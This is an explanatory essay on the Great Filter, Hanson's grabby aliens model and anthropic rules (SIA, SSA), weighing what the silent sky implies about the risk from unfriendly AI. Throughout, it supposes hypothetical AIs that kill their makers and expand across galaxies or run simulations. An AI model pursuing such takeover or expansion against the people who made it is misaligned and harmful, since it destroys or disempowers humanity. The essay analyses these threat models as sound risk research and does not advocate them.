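They start from "hard steps", an idea the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Suppose life has to get through n steps, each so unlikely that it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. Most civilisations should therefore appear around small stars in the distant future, but we have appeared when the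 universe is only 13.8 billion years old.

Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. A grabby civilisation expands fast, visibly changes the space it holds and stops others from arising there. If such civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that arises in unoccupied space must do so before then, however long small stars last.

The model has three parameters:

- **The power n**, which comes from the history of the Earth. Hard steps should be spaced about evenly through the 5.4 billion years or so in which Earth can support life. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which would imply 12 or 13 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which would imply about 4. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value and 3 to 12 as plausible.
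- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear**, which comes from our date. They treat today as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations start. This works even if we never become one, in the way that someone on a strange planet could judge its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.
- **The speed of expansion**, which comes from the silent sky. In the model, grabby civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and the regions we could see would mostly look much larger than the full moon. Since we see none, they must travel fast. The fit strongly disfavours speeds below about a third of the speed of light, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the true figure is over half.

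In the grabby aliens model, each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the model's galaxy density, neighbouring civilisations start very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. If our descendants expand too, they would meet another grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues infer the high speed from the same empty sky, assuming that grabby regions look clearly different, so it isn't independent support for the speed objection. They accept that the difference might be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case we couldn't infer anything about speed from the sky, and astronomers could look for long circular arcs where altered regions begin. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), Kipping and Lewis suggest that searches of distant galaxies could test the model, because our own neighbourhood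 has to be empty for us to be here.

### Why an expanding AI counts as grabby

The definition of a grabby civilisation does not require the original species to be alive. An AI that killed its makers and filled a million galaxies would count as grabby, just as its makers would have if they had filled those galaxies themselves. Hanson and colleagues add that motives hardly matter, because whichever groups expand will come to dominate.

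They call the number of non-grabby civilisations for each grabby one R. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, where AI destroys a share d of civilisations, a is the probability that such an AI expands and s is the probability that surviving makers do,

1/R = da + (1 − d)s

If a and s are both 0.01, then R is 100, no matter how deadly AI is. If deadly AIs usually expand, R is close to 1. Only quiet outcomes, or survivors who don't expand, can make R large.

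With n at 6, Hanson and colleagues find that R must exceed about 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, and 10 million before we should expect one to be active there now, if civilisations last a million years. These figures assume expansion at the speed of light. At half that speed, the first falls to an eighth and the second to a quarter. An informal Twitter poll about humanity's own chances gave a median R of about 2.5.

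This makes an account like Garrett's harder to defend. His figures implied 50 million dead civilisations in the Milky Way. In the grabby model, a galaxy with that history needs an R of roughly 500 billion, meaning that only one civilisation in 500 billion, or the AI that replaced it, ever expands. The earlier limit of 6 in 100 million was much looser because it was based only on silence within our own galaxy.

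### Doubts about the model

Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) have since argued, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, that there may have been none. They accept that the usual candidates, such as complex cells and animals, appear to have arisen only once and are fairly evenly spaced. But they propose that each had to wait until the planet's surface became suitable. On this view, humans appeared late in Earth's habitable life because conditions didn't allow them earlier, and no improbable luck was necessary. They present this as a testable alternative to hard steps, not a refutation.

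The grabby model can accommodate some of this. A fixed wait shortens the time available for the hard steps, which lowers n but keeps the power law. If every step was a wait, however, the power law no longer holds, and we lose both the main reason for thinking we are early and the estimates of when we would meet anyone. The selection effect would remain, because Kipping derives a full universe without hard steps. If Mills and colleagues are right, civilisations like ours are probably more common than Carter thought, which would make it harder for an early filter to explain the silence.

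The claim that we are early also assumes that planets around small, long-lived stars can produce civilisations. Many of these planets may be unsuitable, with one side always facing the star, exposure to violent flares and a tendency to lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues answer that such problems matter only if advanced life has to follow a path much like Earth's, and that many of them would hardly affect an ocean world. They also calculate how early we would be without these planets. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years and n is 6, we are still among roughly the first tenth of civilisations. An outcome with a one-in-ten chance doesn't need aliens to explain it, so this is a much weaker puzzle than the one they start with.

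In a 2024 paper, Walter Barta asks why we aren't members of a grabby civilisation ourselves. If grabby civilisations hold nearly half the universe, most observers should presumably live in one. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* raised much the same question in 2012, and added that if such civilisations contain no observers, spreading across the galaxy starts to sound like another form of extinction.

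Hanson and colleagues avoid the question by comparing us only with civilisations that arise outside anyone else's territory. Whether that comparison is fair depends on the choice of reference class. But the problem is less serious for an unfriendly AI than for a thriving species. A galaxy full of machines that have no experiences adds no observers, so it is not odd that we find ourselves outside it. If the AI instead runs vast numbers of conscious minds, Barta's question applies to it as much as to a thriving species.

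## What the silent sky implies about the risk from AI on Earth

Even if AI can't explain the silent sky, it may still be likely to destroy us. The silence depends on how many civilisations have arisen and how often they, or the machines that displaced them, spread, while our survival depends on what happens on Earth.

Let q be the chance that a given planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and r the chance that something then spreads visibly from that planet. The silent sky shows that q × r is very small, which can be true because q is tiny, even if r is not. Lewis gives an extreme example in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, in which only one planet in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) ever produces intelligent life, but one in ten of the resulting civilisations safely survives the arrival of powerful AI. Nobody would see any aliens, and we would still face a 90% chance of disaster. The insider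 who commented under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suspected "a hidden rarity factor" of this kind, and hoped for one.

An empty sky on its own should change most people's estimates of the risk only a little. In another LessWrong discussion, someone started with a 70% probability that intelligence is rare, 20% that it is common and visible, 5% that it is common but invisible, and 5% that it arises often and destroys itself. An empty sky rules out the 20% case. The probability that intelligence is rare then rises to 87.5%, and the probability of widespread self-destruction rises only from 5% to 6.25%.

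### An argument from silence to safety

Shmi, a LessWrong user, draws a much more comforting conclusion in *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* (2026). The argument combines two rules of thumb: humanity is probably not special, and trends usually continue. If AI keeps growing even after it takes over the Earth, its effects should eventually be visible from other stars. If that can happen here, it has probably happened in countless other places, but we see no sign of it, so either we are unique or the trend stops somewhere.

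Humanity's energy use has grown by about seven orders of magnitude so far, and would have to grow by another 3 to 13 to be visible across interstellar distances. Shmi bets that some unknown limit will stop this growth within the next five to seven orders of magnitude, and concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the usual AI catastrophe but plenty of reason to worry about the Great Filter.

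One commenter thought Shmi's argument deserved no weight. Shmi uses the absence of alien AIs as evidence that AI doesn't destroy civilisations, but we don't see civilisations that survived AI either. The commenter said that, by the same reasoning, their absence would show that AI kills everyone, and considered both arguments unsound. The commenter thought it better to conclude that other star systems are less like ours than we assumed, which again points to an early filter.

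Even if the limit is real, it is five orders of magnitude away and offers no protection, because an AI wouldn't need a thousand times our present energy supply to kill everyone on Earth. Shmi replies that an AI is unlikely to turn the Earth into paperclips and then stop for no reason. But a physical limit on growth would stop an AI for the same reason it would have stopped us. Another commenter pointed out that people would still want to be alive and in control when they reached such a limit.

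### Why a late filter and an expanding AI exclude each other

Shmi's argument does contain a sound idea, which Lewis had stated more carefully. A late filter makes an expanding unfriendly AI less likely, and vice versa. If many civilisations reached our stage and nearly all failed, expanding AIs can't have been the usual cause. Anyone confident that civilisations like ours tend to produce expanding AIs should think that very few such civilisations have existed.

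In the earlier formula, r is at least d × a, where d is the share of civilisations that AI destroys and a is the chance that such an AI expands. Suppose a late filter is strong enough that r is one in a million. If half of all unfriendly AIs expand, d can be at most two in a million. A strong late filter would therefore make this kind of AI catastrophe very unlikely on Earth, if Earth is typical.

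Lewis thought this was substantial evidence that AI accounts for a smaller share of the total risk. How much smaller depends on how likely a late filter is, and his own googol example shows that it is reasonable to think one is unlikely.

In *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is easy to build, we could have built it already or may be about to, so the filter must be behind us. The argument applies to both friendly and unfriendly AI because it concerns only the ability to spread.

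A commenter proposed a third possibility, in which AI is fairly easy to build but species die just before they build it. Someone replied that civilisations would develop technologies in different orders, so the fatal technology would have to come directly before superintelligence in all of them. The suggested candidate was AI-powered weapons. Another commenter questioned the claim that colonisation is easy, arguing that if there is a Great Filter, something surprising must happen somewhere, so the claim needs much stronger support than an ordinary best guess. That seems right, and it weakens every argument that treats expansion as the default.

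In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller (2018) builds Bayesian models of the same conflict. In these models, we have evidence for both the Great Filter and unfriendly AI, but know that at most one of them threatens us. He finds that humanity should possibly be more hopeful with convincing evidence for both dangers than for only one.

This can happen when we doubt our own judgement. Suppose, using invented figures, that a late filter and an expanding AI each have a 20% chance of being our fate, with a 60% chance of neither. There is a 90% chance that our judgement is sound, meaning we always find convincing evidence of a real danger and find it for an imaginary danger only 1% of the time. Otherwise we are alarmists, who find convincing evidence for half of all dangers, real or imaginary.

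Convincing evidence for just one danger then puts the chance of doom at about 90%. Convincing evidence for both puts it at about 47%, because at least one alarm must be false and we are probably alarmists. But if we were certain that our judgement was sound, the chance would be 97% with one alarm and 98.5% with two. So the second alarm lowers the chance of doom only because it shows that we are probably bad at judging risks.

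Miller (2023) still thought AI was dangerous, and in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* cautiously put our chance of surviving superintelligence at between 10% and 40%.

### How SIA makes a late filter likely

Grace argues that a late filter, which many people consider fairly unlikely, is close to certain under the self-indication assumption (SIA). SIA weights each hypothesis by how many observers it puts in our situation.

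*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives a simple example of reasoning from one's own existence. Two kinds of galaxy are equally common, but the first averages 1,000 inhabited planets and the second averages one. Someone who knew only that they lived on an inhabited planet should bet a thousand to one that their galaxy is of the first kind. This is ordinary sampling, because both kinds of galaxy exist. The self-indication assumption (SIA) applies the same weighting to whole possible universes, only one of which is real, and most of the controversy is about that step.

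Grace applied the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the filter in *SIA doomsday*, using a diagram of three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another, and before space colonisation in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each early-filter world, and all three do in the late-filter world. Of the five places where we might find ourselves, three are in the late-filter world, so its probability rises from a third to 60%. With millions of planets, it would rise almost to certainty.

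Hanson reported the argument on Overcoming Bias under the title *Very Bad News*. He had adopted SIA years before, partly because it blocks the ordinary Doomsday Argument. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) gives a figure of about 50 billion people born before us. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all humans as the reference class, our early place is a thousand times more likely if there will be 100 billion people in total than if there will be 100 trillion. SIA cancels this effect by giving the larger total a thousand times more weight.

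Grace explains in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* that the effects of the two rules don't cancel in the filter case, because we are also unsure how many civilisations on other planets are at our own stage. Both rules make a world with more of these civilisations more probable. Hanson wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and was far keener to improve humanity's refuges.

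### "SIA says AI is no big threat"

Grace's companion post takes the argument to AI in four steps:

1. If an AI from Earth took over much of the reachable universe, our star would have passed the entire Great Filter.
2. Had anyone else in our past light cone produced such an AI, it would already have remade our surroundings, which look natural. So we would be the first.
3. The whole strength of the filter would then have to lie in the steps before us.
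4. That would make civilisations at our stage extremely rare, so SIA counts heavily against it. The hypothesis loses probability by a factor equal to the extra early filtering it needs.

She also has an argument that doesn't rely on SIA. Learning that the total filter is very large should make us expect bigger obstacles behind us and ahead of us, and an AI could expand from Earth only if the obstacles ahead were tiny. This argument is valid but probably weak. Work by Anders Sandberg and colleagues suggests that estimates of how often life begins could be wrong by more than 200 orders of magnitude, so the early steps could easily account for the whole filter.

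Grace concludes that we are less likely than we thought to colonise space, either peacefully or "horribly" (through an unfriendly AI). This conclusion is narrower than her title suggests. The argument lowers the probability of an AI that expands into space, but not of a quiet outcome such as a war fought with AI weapons. If quiet outcomes are common to many planets, SIA makes them more likely.

Under SSA, Grace's answer depends on whether the reference class includes AIs. If it does, an AI explosion could create so many minds that we would be extraordinarily unusual to be among the few humans before it, so we should strongly expect it not to happen. If only humans count, an AI that ends human history soon would make our place in that history more typical, so we should strongly expect it. Both results come from the Doomsday Argument. Even without AIs, the reference class can be defined in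 several ways. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* notes that one could run the argument for *Homo sapiens* and for the whole genus *Homo* at the same time.

Grace's honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compared SIA and SSA with a third rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, which weights a world by the chance that anyone in it has exactly your experiences. She accepted that at most one of the three could be correct. But she wrote in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that all three basically imply larger future filters than we would otherwise expect, although SSA does so only for some reference classes. This result concerns extinction in general, and SSA can imply either a higher or a lower risk from an expanding AI in particular.

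### A worked example

Consider three hypotheses:

- **H1:** an early filter leaves one civilisation at our stage, ours, and an expanding AI lies ahead.
- **H2:** a million civilisations reach our stage, and something quiet stops them all.
- **H3:** a million reach our stage, and many of them produce expanding AIs.

The silent sky almost rules out H3. If 1% of H3's civilisations produce an expanding AI, and only one in a hundred of those AIs is visible to us, we would expect to see 100 of them. The chance of seeing none would be e^(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. A millionfold boost from SIA would be far too small to offset this.

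That leaves H1 and H2. Suppose we start out thinking H1 is 99 times as likely as H2.

| | H1: alone, expanding AI ahead | H2: a million, all stopped quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 99 | 1 |
| Probability without SIA | 99% | 1% |
| Odds after SIA | 99 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability with SIA | about 0.01% | about 99.99% |

The same evidence makes the expanding AI almost certain or almost impossible, depending on which philosophical rule we apply. For H1 to remain more likely under the self-indication assumption (SIA), its prior odds would have to be more than a million to one in its favour.

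Under both hypotheses, though, humanity comes to a bad end, so SIA changes the likely cause of the disaster without making us any safer. It also doesn't make human expansion more likely relative to AI expansion. If half of H1's probability went to a future in which humans survived and expanded themselves, SIA would reduce the probability of that future by the same factor as that of the AI takeover, and each would end up at about 0.005%. So if anything from Earth ever spreads to the stars, the chance that it is an unfriendly AI is unchanged.

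### Objections to the SIA argument

*SIA won't doom you*, an early objection by someone who had initially accepted Grace's argument, concerns timing. It points out that we know roughly how old the galaxy is, and that every argument about the filter depends on time. If a million civilisations had all reached our stage this century, none would have had time to spread, and we could infer nothing about their future from a silent sky. The SIA argument for doom therefore has to assume that many civilisations now means many civilisations millions of years ago. This seems a fair assumption, since many planets are much older than Earth. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* also raised an objection, but its writer then withdrew it and accepted the argument.

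A more damaging reply came from Carl Shulman, whose argument Mark Xu wrote up from interviews. Shulman accepts SIA for the sake of argument and asks where most observers in our apparent situation would be. A civilisation that filled many galaxies could use a small fraction of its resources to run detailed simulations of worlds like ours, with conscious inhabitants. If it produced a trillion times as many of these observers per galaxy as a universe full of short-lived natural civilisations would, SIA would favour expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one. SIA would then imply that we probably live in a simulation, and would not strongly favour either answer on whether the filter outside the simulation is late.

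Suppose the expander in H1 of the worked example simulates a billion civilisations that look like ours from the inside. H1 then has about a billion civilisations in our apparent situation and H2 still has a million, so the odds favour H1 again, by 99,000 to one. An unfriendly AI might well run such simulations, for example to predict the behaviour of rivals it expects to meet. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), which suggests that advanced civilisations are dormant until the universe cools, adds that both SSA and SIA may favour the view that we live in a simulation of history.

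One reader of Xu's account defended a version of Grace's conclusion. If we assume we are not in a simulation, simulated people are not counted and SIA favours a late filter again. If we are in one, it will probably end before we spread into space, because simulating an early civilisation takes far fewer resources than simulating one that has filled a galaxy. For practical purposes, the unsimulated case may matter more, since our choices there could have much larger effects.

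Others reject SIA itself. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, physicists have two equally good theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. SIA favours that theory by a trillion to one before anyone does an experiment, which many people find absurd. Shulman and Xu don't endorse SIA either.

Rejecting SIA has a drawback, however, in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between awakenings. Over many repetitions, a third of her awakenings follow heads, and SIA gives heads that same probability when she wakes. Someone who rejects SIA may have to give heads a probability of one half instead.

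Grace's argument no longer works if every hypothesis implies an infinite universe with infinitely many civilisations at our stage, because SIA then doesn't favour the hypotheses in which those civilisations are closer together. Applying SSA within such a universe brings back the ordinary Doomsday Argument.

### What a fuller model finds

In 2022 Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model, with wide uncertainty about each quantity, and applied the different rules to it. Under SIA, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1% for each of three starting assumptions. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, had already found that SIA lowers the odds that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand, and Cook's model gives the same result. In the world that best fits his evidence, about 2.5% of civilisations become grabby.

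Using SSA with a reference class of observers in civilisations that haven't become grabby, Cook found a 64% to 92% probability that we are alone, depending on the starting assumptions. Cook was about 85% confident that there are no grabby civilisations in the part of the universe we could ever reach. This contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly use the same reference class. The disagreement depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, Cook's result reverses and grabby civilisations become likely.

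Cook's 2.5% includes expanding AIs as well as surviving makers. But he didn't let the share fall below 1%, which excludes worlds like H2, so his model can't be used to estimate how much SIA would change the probability of an expanding AI if total, quiet failure were allowed. As Shulman argued, SIA no longer predicts doom for civilisations outside the simulations when Cook adds simulated observers.

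Cook prefers to ask how we should act, given that similar people elsewhere may make the same choices as us. On this approach, someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should act as if other grabby civilisations almost certainly exist, while someone who cares about average wellbeing should usually act as if they don't.

The presence of other civilisations can reverse Grace's advice about priorities. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) calculated that under SIA, others would already have colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the time anything from Earth arrived, and would eventually reach most of the rest. If their colonies would be good, human extinction from a cause other than AI is a smaller loss than it seems, because someone else will use the space, whereas an expanding AI from Earth could take some of that space from them.
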